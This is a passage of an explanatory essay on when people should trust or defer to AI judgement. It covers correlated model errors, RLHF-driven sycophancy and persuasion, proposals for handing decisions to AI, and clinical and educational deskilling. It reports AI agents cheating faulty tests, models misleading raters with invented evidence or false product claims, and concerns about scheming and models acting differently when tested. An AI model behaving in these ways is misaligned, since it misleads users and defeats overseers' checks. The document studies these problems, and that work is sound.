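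Human groups also overlook what only one member knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in groups of four AI agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while each agent held facts of its own that favoured the better one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right.

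Even so, people's errors seem to be less alike than models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on sentence tasks like these, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison probably favours people, because Kohli treated the answer most people chose as correct, so a mistake that most of them shared would not count as an error. Forecasting gives a rougher comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, and cites earlier research in which the usual figure for human forecasters was 0.1 to 0.3. Three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77, compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2.

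People have also built institutions that partly make up for their tendency to agree. Anthropic's examples are courts, which can protect a lone witness, and peer review, which can give weight to a dissenting reviewer. Anthropic thinks agents have no equivalent yet, and no reputation to lose. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) adds that scientists can punish a human colleague for misconduct, but punishment means nothing to an agent. Developers can still measure how often a model misses errors and replace it if the rate is too high, which partly serves the purpose of a reputation.

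### When a second system helps

Checking is most useful when an error is easier to find than to avoid, as with formal proofs. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and check one another's solutions, then measured how much more often an answer was right once a checker had accepted it. The improvement was larger for Sudoku, logic and school mathematics than for questions that depend on factual recall. Checking the date of a battle, for example, requires the same information as answering the question.

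A checker also has to be good enough for the task. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify the errors of stronger models. This limits how far people can use an older model they know well to supervise a newer one.

A checker is also more useful if it works differently from the system it checks. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having them checked by a model from another family. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled their own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that on questions about medical images, every model tested was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, even when it wasn't told which model had made them.

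But choosing a checker from another family may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If one accepts a share p of false claims, the other accepts a share q, and their errors have correlation r, the answer is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Suppose one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and a second accepts 5 per cent. If the correlation between these errors is 0.36, both models accept 2.9 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 2.2 per cent, while halving the second model's error rate instead reduces it to 1.9 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues used one kind of probe to read 15 models' verdicts from their activations, and found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. Joint acceptance of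 false claims was 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent between them. With another kind of probe, joint acceptance was slightly higher between families. A more accurate checker can therefore be a better choice than one from a different company.

Even a different type of AI system may not catch another's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that grader's confident errors.

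Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models, in separate questions, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models answer yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. The method misses models that get both questions wrong, because their answers don't contradict each other. Regnault's comparisons likewise could not expose an error that all air thermometers shared.

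The final check on an AI system's work is most reliable when it doesn't depend on another model's opinion. Mo describes a project in which a neural network found patterns in data about knots, and mathematicians then proved the conjectures those patterns suggested. Similarly, Lean's kernel can check AI-written proofs, and experiments can test predictions about proteins.

But the final check has to be sound. Vaid's agents learned to cheat because the system accepted any program that passed a faulty test. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. The doctor's hormone test is a better check because its errors are mostly unrelated to what the three models read in training.

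## Should an AI's judgement replace your own where no answer can be checked?

No test can confirm that a frail woman of 90 should have a heart operation, in the way that a hormone test can confirm Addison's disease. Suppose the operation might give her two more good years or leave her confused for the rest of her life. Her doctors can estimate the chance of each outcome from the records of similar patients, but no records show how much risk of confusion two good years are worth. If her family asks an AI system what to do, its answer will depend on both the chance of each outcome and a judgement about how much risk is worth taking.

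Questions of strategy are hard to check for a different reason. A government deciding whether to sign an arms treaty may learn 20 years later whether a war broke out, but that is too late to help with the decision, and it will never learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently. In ethics and philosophy, there may be no later event that could test the answer.

Success on checkable questions is some evidence about these cases. Advice about the operation will be poor if the AI system gets the medical facts wrong or contradicts itself, and tests can detect both. But a system may score highly because it has learned to give correct answers or because it has learned to give answers that graders accept. If the graders always know the right answer, both kinds of system get the same score, even on 10,000 questions. They differ only where graders make mistakes, and graders have no answer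 key for moral questions.

### Convincing answers and correct answers

Companies train language models partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The second model's predictions are the scores used to train the language model.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran an early test of how training on human feedback affects raters who are short of time. Evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. Other readers, with no time limit, had already established the right answers. After the model was trained on general preference data, evaluators approved of its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. They accepted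 wrong answers 70.2 per cent of the time, up from 46.7 per cent. The model had got better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence. In a similar test with computer programs, evaluators accepted faulty programs 18 percentage points more often after training.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature. When the assistant had no information on whether the cheapest product had the feature, it claimed that the product did in 20.9 per cent of cases before RLHF and 84.5 per cent afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. The model's own estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims, so training had mostly weakened the connection between the two.

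One remedy is to ask for approval later. *RLHS* (2025) describes an experiment in which people's satisfaction with an approval-trained shopping assistant dropped sharply once they saw what they had bought. Another model, trained on ratings that accounted for simulated outcomes, did better when people judged it in hindsight. This works for shopping because buyers can eventually judge the product itself. The family of the woman with the heart condition will see only one outcome, and they won't be able to tell from it whether the risk was worth taking.

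These experiments used small models, and newer evidence complicates the idea that raters simply like flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three sets of human ratings, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right. But for contested moral and personal claims, which are the hardest to check, the gap was 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points, noticeably larger than the overall figure in two of the three sets.

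Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how this happens, and the arithmetic of a common form of RLHF gives the general idea. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one 55 times in 100. The flattering answer then earns a reward that is higher by d = ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by

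e^(d/β),

where β is a setting that limits how far training can move the model from its starting point. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that used to flatter half the time would now do so 88 per cent of the time.

On questions of value, raters may not have a stable preference for a model to learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often give ratings without holding a real opinion, or make one up on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the paper's data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

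### Can users tell the difference?

Users could protect themselves if they noticed which advisers were usually wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and one that was always wrong 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the one that was always wrong 48 per cent, which was not a reliable difference. People asking for moral advice never get such feedback. The researchers had picked questions that people tend to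 get wrong, however, so the results may exaggerate how easily people are misled on familiar subjects.

A similar problem appears in a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Special training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' factual claims less accurate.

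People may also like advice that serves them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to resolve the conflict. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants still trusted it more than one that did not flatter them, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of good advice, especially when nobody asks the other person in the conflict.

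### Tests for questions without an answer key

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests ways to find out whether good performance carries over to work that nobody can check. One is to train a model with deliberately hurried or poorly informed graders, then have careful experts mark its work. If the model has learned only to satisfy graders, the experts should find many errors that the original graders missed. Developers could repeat this with graders of different quality to estimate how quickly performance falls as work becomes harder to check.

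He also suggests testing the model on a subject that was once as confused as AI strategy is now but that experts now understand better, such as part of string theory. Developers would remove the later results from the training data and see whether the model could make sensible progress from the early stage. They could also ask it to reproduce unpublished research, since it can't have learned the conclusions in training.

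These tests would make success on checkable questions much better evidence, because they measure whether that success carries over to unchecked work instead of assuming it does. Greenblatt acknowledges their limits. If the experts share a mistake, a model that agrees with them will appear right. Checking a project that took the equivalent of several years may take years. The tests would also be worthless if the model detected them and behaved differently, a problem he sets aside for separate treatment.

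Ethics may also be unsuited to this kind of extrapolation. Queloz (2025) argues in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* that AI moral advisers face limits because moral truth is not systematic. If moral truths don't fit together into one consistent system, an adviser can't work out the answer to a new dilemma from settled ones as reliably as it could work out a new sum. Someone who thinks a few general principles cover all of ethics will find this less worrying, but philosophers have not agreed on those principles.

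### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Even if an AI system has passed every available test, its user still has to decide how much weight to give her own opinion. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive should replace a person's own reasons rather than be added to them. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea, called preemption, from action to belief.

The main argument for deferring to an AI is based on track records, and it resembles the argument against overriding a formula that predicts better than its user. If an adviser is right more often than you are, and you can't tell in which disagreements you are the one who is right, you will do better to follow the adviser every time.

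In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems could count as authorities in this sense, but argues against treating their judgements as preemptive. An authority may have missed something that a layperson knows, and users of a successful, opaque system are especially likely to assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Preemption can also trap people in a community that has taught them to trust the wrong authority, and AI systems that select what people read could make the trap harder to notice. Someone who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output may also end up with no reasons she understands.

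Lange thinks AI systems lack the hesitation and incoherence that can expose a bad human authority. This is less true of language models, which can express doubt and give reasons, but those doubts and reasons don't reliably show how the model produced its answer.

He proposes that people treat an AI output as part of their total evidence. The odds form of probability shows how this differs from preemption. Suppose an AI system predicts that the operation will lengthen the woman's life, and its record puts the odds that it is right at 9 to 1. Her daughter knows that her mother stopped taking her medicines after the last operation, which the system was not told. If this evidence favours the opposite conclusion by 4 to 1, the combined odds are 9 to 4, a 69 per cent chance that the system is right. If it favours the opposite conclusion by 20 to 1, the chance falls to 31 per cent. Preemption would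 leave it at 90 per cent in both cases.

A defender of preemption can reply that people are bad at weighing their own evidence. If the daughter's evidence deserves only 2 to 1 and she gives it 20 to 1, she will reject advice that has an 82 per cent chance of being right. Copying a good adviser can therefore be better than weighing everything, unless people weigh it well. Lange's detailed rule is fairly close to a compromise between the two. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference if the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

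The daughter's information about the medicines meets the last condition, so she should at least give it to the system and ask again. The first condition matters more for the moral part of her question. Nobody has validated an AI system on judging how much risk two good years are worth, and it is unclear how anyone could, so under this rule she should not defer to one on this. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) asks that AI agents show competence and make claims that others can prove wrong. This creates a similar difficulty for moral advisers, because both requirements are much easier to meet for a forecast than for a verdict about what matters.

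### Is there something wrong with moral deference?

Many philosophers would object to pure moral deference even if the adviser were known to be reliable. They distinguish it from relying on someone who knows more facts. If a surgeon tells the daughter that the operation would be cruel because the recovery is extremely painful, she can accept the surgeon's word about the pain and draw the moral conclusion herself. In pure deference, she would know all the relevant facts and believe that the operation was wrong only because someone had told her so.

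Philosophers who object to deferring on moral questions disagree about why. Some think people lack the evidence they need, since they can't identify moral experts without already knowing many moral answers. This is again the problem of calibration, which better tests might reduce. Others, such as Alison Hills, think a good person should understand why an act is right and do it for that reason. Even a reliable adviser, whether a priest or a language model, can't supply this understanding by giving only verdicts, but might by explaining the reasons.

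The objection is serious but not always decisive. Someone who must act tonight and knows that grief is clouding her judgement may do better to follow a wise friend, even if it would have been better to understand for herself. Many critics of moral deference accept that people may sometimes defer. It also matters whose decision it is. The mother may have clear wishes, and neither her daughter nor an AI system can overrule them merely by reasoning better about the value of life.

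Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, defends following guidance that one doesn't understand. A child who avoids the stove because her parents told her to is as safe from burns as one who knows about heat. Courts sometimes accept another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour, and argues that it lets people achieve more than they could by working everything out themselves. However, he assumes that the guidance succeeds, and thinks the only way to judge an inscrutable process is by its outcomes. A parent's advice about stoves can be judged that way. But people disagree about what would count as success in the moral part of the operation, so his defence does not cover it.

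People seem willing to defer anyway. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice influenced them with or without an argument, and also when the researchers attributed it to a human moral adviser. The researchers conclude that the difficulty of the dilemma explains the influence better than the chatbot's ability to argue. If so, requiring AI systems to give reasons may do little to stop people from adopting their moral verdicts.

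### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

The same problem arises for companies and governments, with far more at stake. Writers on AI strategy distinguish between handing over trust and handing over decisions. An organisation hands over trust when it relies on an AI system not to do it serious harm, though the system could. This is a looser sense of "trust" than Baier's, since perhaps nobody could hold the system responsible. An organisation hands over decisions when the system in practice determines what happens, even if a person still signs the order.

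A hospital that lets software run its drug pumps on doctors' instructions places a good deal of trust in the software but hands over few decisions, whereas an ethics committee that approves whatever an AI system recommends has handed over decisions, although it could still refuse. An AI system that never lied or disobeyed would be safe to trust with carrying out instructions, but it could still decide badly if its aims differed from those of the people affected. The distinction between trusting a system and handing over decisions to it is not sharp. The employees of any company could ruin it if they all chose to, but shareholders seldom think they have handed over control. The important questions are how much oversight remains and whether anyone uses it.

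Greenblatt considers the extreme case, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing the risks of AI and choosing a strategy. He thinks competition may force developers to hand over this work in a hurry, though he would much prefer more time. He says the systems must not scheme (secretly pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate), must do good work on tasks nobody can check, and must accept correction and shutdown through an official channel. He also thinks developers should choose systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because stronger ones are harder to oversee and probably more likely to scheme.

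Developers do not have to hand over everything at once. If the systems were good at research but poor at strategy, people could go on choosing the strategy. Early systems would not have to be perfect, because they would help make later ones more reliable. Greenblatt gives the systems a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks if they start out well and have a small lead over other dangers. He is much less sure how hard it is to start out well. His 90 per cent estimate is also a judgement that nobody can yet check. In his plan, people keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

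### Would reflective AI decide better?

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay published by the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes handing those decisions to AI systems as well. The author argues that AI systems could become more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with rapid technological change. Nearly every past society accepted practices that now seem terrible, such as torture or slavery, so the present one is probably making grave mistakes too. Human leaders who only consulted a wise AI system might ignore its most important advice, because people resist the moral changes that require the most sacrifice from them.

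The essay proposes delaying the handover until AI systems meet six conditions. We would need strong evidence that they are not scheming, are good at philosophy, would revise their values in response to new arguments, have otherwise stable aims, and are intelligent enough for the decisions in question. They would also need a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

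Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over such a system to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works only if people already know that the system is better. Carlsen's wins show that he is better at chess, but there is no equivalent record for ethics. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers to judge the systems and designing philosophy tests, but also expects moral truth to look strange to people. If the philosophers agree with a system's conclusions, that tells them little about how it would do on questions where they are wrong. When they disagree with it, they have to decide whether the system is better at philosophy or only more persuasive.

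The best reply is that philosophers might recognise a good argument they could not have invented, as mathematicians often do with proofs. If a system's arguments survive years of hostile criticism, that is some reason to trust it. But philosophical arguments can't be checked mechanically, as formal proofs can, and the experiments on RLHF and persuasion show that people can come to accept bad arguments more readily. The case for letting AI systems find and criticise moral arguments is therefore much stronger than the case for letting them settle moral questions.

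Another objection is that people are entitled to govern themselves even if someone else would do it better. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and that democracy may be valuable only because it leads to good results. Bentham's Bulldog adds that most future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands could exclude far more beings than it protects. As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided how to use the rest of the universe.

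The comparison with representatives leaves out that voters can remove a representative at the next election without having to prove that they could govern better. The argument about digital minds is stronger if such minds will exist in great numbers and have interests of their own, but both assumptions are disputed. Even if both are true, they support giving digital minds a say, not giving the wisest AI system the final word. The compromise would also need the consent of people who have not been asked.

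A handover may also be impossible to undo. Bentham's Bulldog points out that keeping power in human hands can have irreversible effects too, since people have preserved harmful institutions for centuries and may have little time to correct the next mistake. The essay recommends that an early handover include a legal process for taking power back, similar to a constitutional convention, but says a full handover would eventually give AI systems control of the legal system, so the process would work only if they chose to honour it. A government that waits can still hand over power later, though it may make serious mistakes in the meantime. If it hands over a limited task for a fixed period and keeps the staff and equipment to resume the work, it can also take the task back without the system's permission.

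## What is lost when people stop doing the work themselves?

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers a king his new invention, writing, as an aid to memory. The king replies that writing will weaken memory, because people who can look things up will stop exercising theirs. He also says that people who have read a lot without being taught will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a written text can't answer questions, because it gives the same words whatever the reader asks.

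The king was probably right about memory, since few people today can recite an epic poem. But readers gained records that outlast any memory, and almost nobody would give those up to get the old skill back.

Pocket calculators raised a similar fear, and this time researchers could measure the effect. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. Pupils who used them alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and often improved them, except in fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies also found no general harm. However, these pupils still had arithmetic lessons and had to decide which calculation to do, while a pupil who gives the whole problem to a language model practises neither arithmetic nor choosing the calculation.

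Some skills also become less necessary. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports one surgeon's recollection. Nabil Chehade used to worry that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques have improved enough for surgeons to deal with many complications without open surgery.

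### Missing what the machine misses

People can become less vigilant without losing any skill. One example is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Aviation researchers described it first, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on it in medicine.

In one of these, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong.

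The same radiologists saw both kinds of suggestion, so this is good evidence that the suggestions changed their ratings. We can't infer much from it about how often this happens in hospitals, where AI systems are wrong much less often and patients' treatment depends on the result. Correct suggestions may also have caused part of the gap by helping the radiologists.

Radiologists can also miss cancers when the AI flags nothing. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the typical reader found 71 per cent alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

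*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the doctors given bad advice scored about 23 points lower on those cases. Random assignment makes it very likely that the bad advice caused the difference. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

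Doctors can still do better with AI than without it. A Swedish trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and cancers discovered between screenings were no more common with AI. The AI may have led radiologists to miss some cancers, but it helped them find more overall. Automation bias may not be specific to machines. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

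### The endoscopists

The best-known evidence that experts get worse at their own work comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the colon and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the results for 19 endoscopists, each of whom had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards.

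A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload might explain the fall. The study did not report how long the endoscopists spent looking. The patients also differed between the two periods, though the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and this makes the fall harder to explain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain even if the software did cause it.

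*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. It measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
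| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but this does not rule out a loss of skill. A fall to about 23 per cent in the experienced group's rate would be within the margin of error. The inexperienced endoscopists had many more months of practice by the end, which could have hidden some harm from the software.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade after endoscopists stop using the software. Endoscopists used to seeing suspicious spots marked may look less carefully on days without the software, then become careful again after giving it up. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill,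 but it would matter just as much to a patient examined on one of those days.

Skills may be harder to recover after people have relied on a tool for longer. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a group of accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than ten years. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Learning with a language model

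Beginners may never acquire the skill. This is easier to test, because researchers can randomly assign who gets help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics. Those with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than the others in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), most of this harm disappeared when students used a version designed to guide their learning.

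Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after about ten minutes. In their first experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 for the first 12 problems but lost it without warning for the last three. That group solved 57 per cent of the last three, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent.

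However, this comparison was unfair because the researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying the AI's answers. After all exclusions, the group working alone had lost 43 people and the AI group only six. A second experiment, with 667 people, avoided this problem by first giving everyone a short test without AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71 against 77 per cent). The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

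The second experiment supports a causal claim, but only about a small, immediate effect. It doesn't show that anyone lost an ability, because the people who worked alone had just practised on 11 more problems and may have improved more. Participants who said they had used the AI mainly for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent. This fits the result with the guided tutor, but participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been more motivated.

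Lenharo also reports a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

People may not notice that they have learned less. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a board game with AI help did not play reliably better on their own than people who had never had help, but they rated their own success higher. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a king fears that readers will likewise overestimate what they know.

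The studies do not all agree. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2024 study that found an immediate benefit from AI and no later loss. The randomised trials mostly test people soon after they have used AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers nearly three years of work on a commercial mathematics platform and also finds less learning, but the students were not randomly assigned to use AI.

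### Intellectual debt

People can also use things that nobody can explain yet, as they did with aspirin for most of a century. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, adds the example of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, whose leaflet states that its mechanism is unknown. He uses the term "intellectual debt" for discovering the answer first and the explanation later. He thinks such debt is often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he worries that machine learning lets people build up this debt in almost every field at once.

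Without a theory, it is hard to predict how a system will handle unusual cases. For example, students at MIT painted a model turtle so that Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle from every angle.

Systems can also affect one another in ways nobody planned. In 2011 a biologist noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking more than $1.7 million for a used book about flies. Each day one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its own at 1.27059 times the first's. Together these rules raised the price by about 26.8% a day, enough to take a $100 book past $1.7 million in 41 days. The biologist could work this out because both rules were simple. If both sellers had used neural networks, he might have seen only that the price kept rising.

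The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of unexplained products. Ten drugs make 45 pairs that might interact badly, while 100 drugs make 4,950. Zittrain's third worry is that companies may be satisfied with answers that work and public funding may follow them, leaving fewer people looking for explanations.

He proposes a public "balance sheet" that records where people rely on unexplained answers. Companies with widely used systems might have to deposit their data and algorithms for academics to study. Researchers could then start with the cases where a failure would do the most harm. The proposal seems sensible, but the comparison with debt is slightly too optimistic, because a borrower usually knows how much they owe, whereas nobody knows in advance whether an opaque system's success has an explanation that people could understand.

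### From a proof to a theory

In mathematics, people can be certain of an answer without understanding it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides problem-solving into five stages. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, and someone explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest and accept it, and finally they build it into the standard theory that students learn. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable. During it, mathematicians connect the result to related results and often find a better proof.

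When mathematicians did all the work themselves, solving a hard problem usually led to new methods and trained new researchers, so they could treat solved problems as a rough measure of progress. Tao says AI has in many cases greatly sped up the first two stages, generating and verifying proofs. He expects "proof indigestion", with unfinished work piling up at one stage after another. A field that can absorb 20 results a year but receives 200 will have a backlog of 1,800 after ten years.

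AI can also help write explanations, but Tao thinks very smooth writing can make a proof harder to learn from. In a human proof, an unusually careful lemma or a sudden change of notation often shows where the author struggled, and so where the reader should slow down. He suggests that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to publish and reward, but not for deciding whether to believe a theorem.

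In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), Max Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, doubts that digesting AI proofs can replace writing one's own. He argues that mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves. He points out that when Tao explained an AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on his blog, the thoughts he reported also came from an AI. Weinreich compares this to a beginner who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

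The comparison fits someone who only passes on what an AI has written, but that person would fail Tao's rule because they could not answer an expert's questions after the talk. Mathematicians learn most of what they know from other people's proofs, so they can understand a proof without having written it. Weinreich's argument is stronger as a point about training. Students who never struggle to construct a proof may not learn to read one critically, much as the engineers who used AI did worst at finding errors.

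### Which research should people delegate?

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, try to say which scientific work people should keep. Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher, assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that their argument will not expire as AI improves. They hold that one essential aim of science is lasting human understanding, shared across a community and used for human ends. From this they derive a test with two parts:

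1. Researchers may hand a task to AI only if scientists as a community can still explain, defend and challenge the results without the AI's help, and will not lose the skills this takes.
2. Accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The result of the test depends on the kind of work. In a review of published studies, researchers gain most of their understanding from combining the findings, so AI can search for and sort the papers. An anthropologist learns by living among people, so AI can't take over the fieldwork without changing the research. AI can do much of the checking of results, provided researchers understand the work it is checking. Researchers should keep the final judgement on what the results mean. Beginners should do the skill-building parts of each stage without AI until they are competent.

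Heidari and Mohseni only partly followed their own advice. Heidari wrote the thesis and first draft without AI, but she reports that the wording of the two-part test came from suggestions by Claude, which also drafted several later passages. Their rules allow this if they can defend every claim.

One objection is that science has always lost understanding. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers can do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when one group stopped doing a task, understanding of it usually passed to others, such as toolmakers or teachers. This is true of statistical software, but less so of litmus, which people used for centuries before anyone understood it. More convincingly, they also reply that older tools did particular steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can also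 do the checking and criticism that would have helped people notice a mistake.

Another objection is that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium, which they prescribe for bipolar disorder, works. Heidari and Mohseni accept this. They say doctors can use a treatment found by AI as soon as clinical trials show that it works, but researchers should label the finding "verified" rather than "understood" and keep looking for an explanation.

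This reply removes most of the conflict, because patients do not have to wait for a theory. But people can do a lot without one. Doctors could use anaesthesia safely because they knew what success looked like and could watch the patient and adjust the dose. Such medicines therefore give little support to using an unexplained answer when nobody can tell whether it worked.

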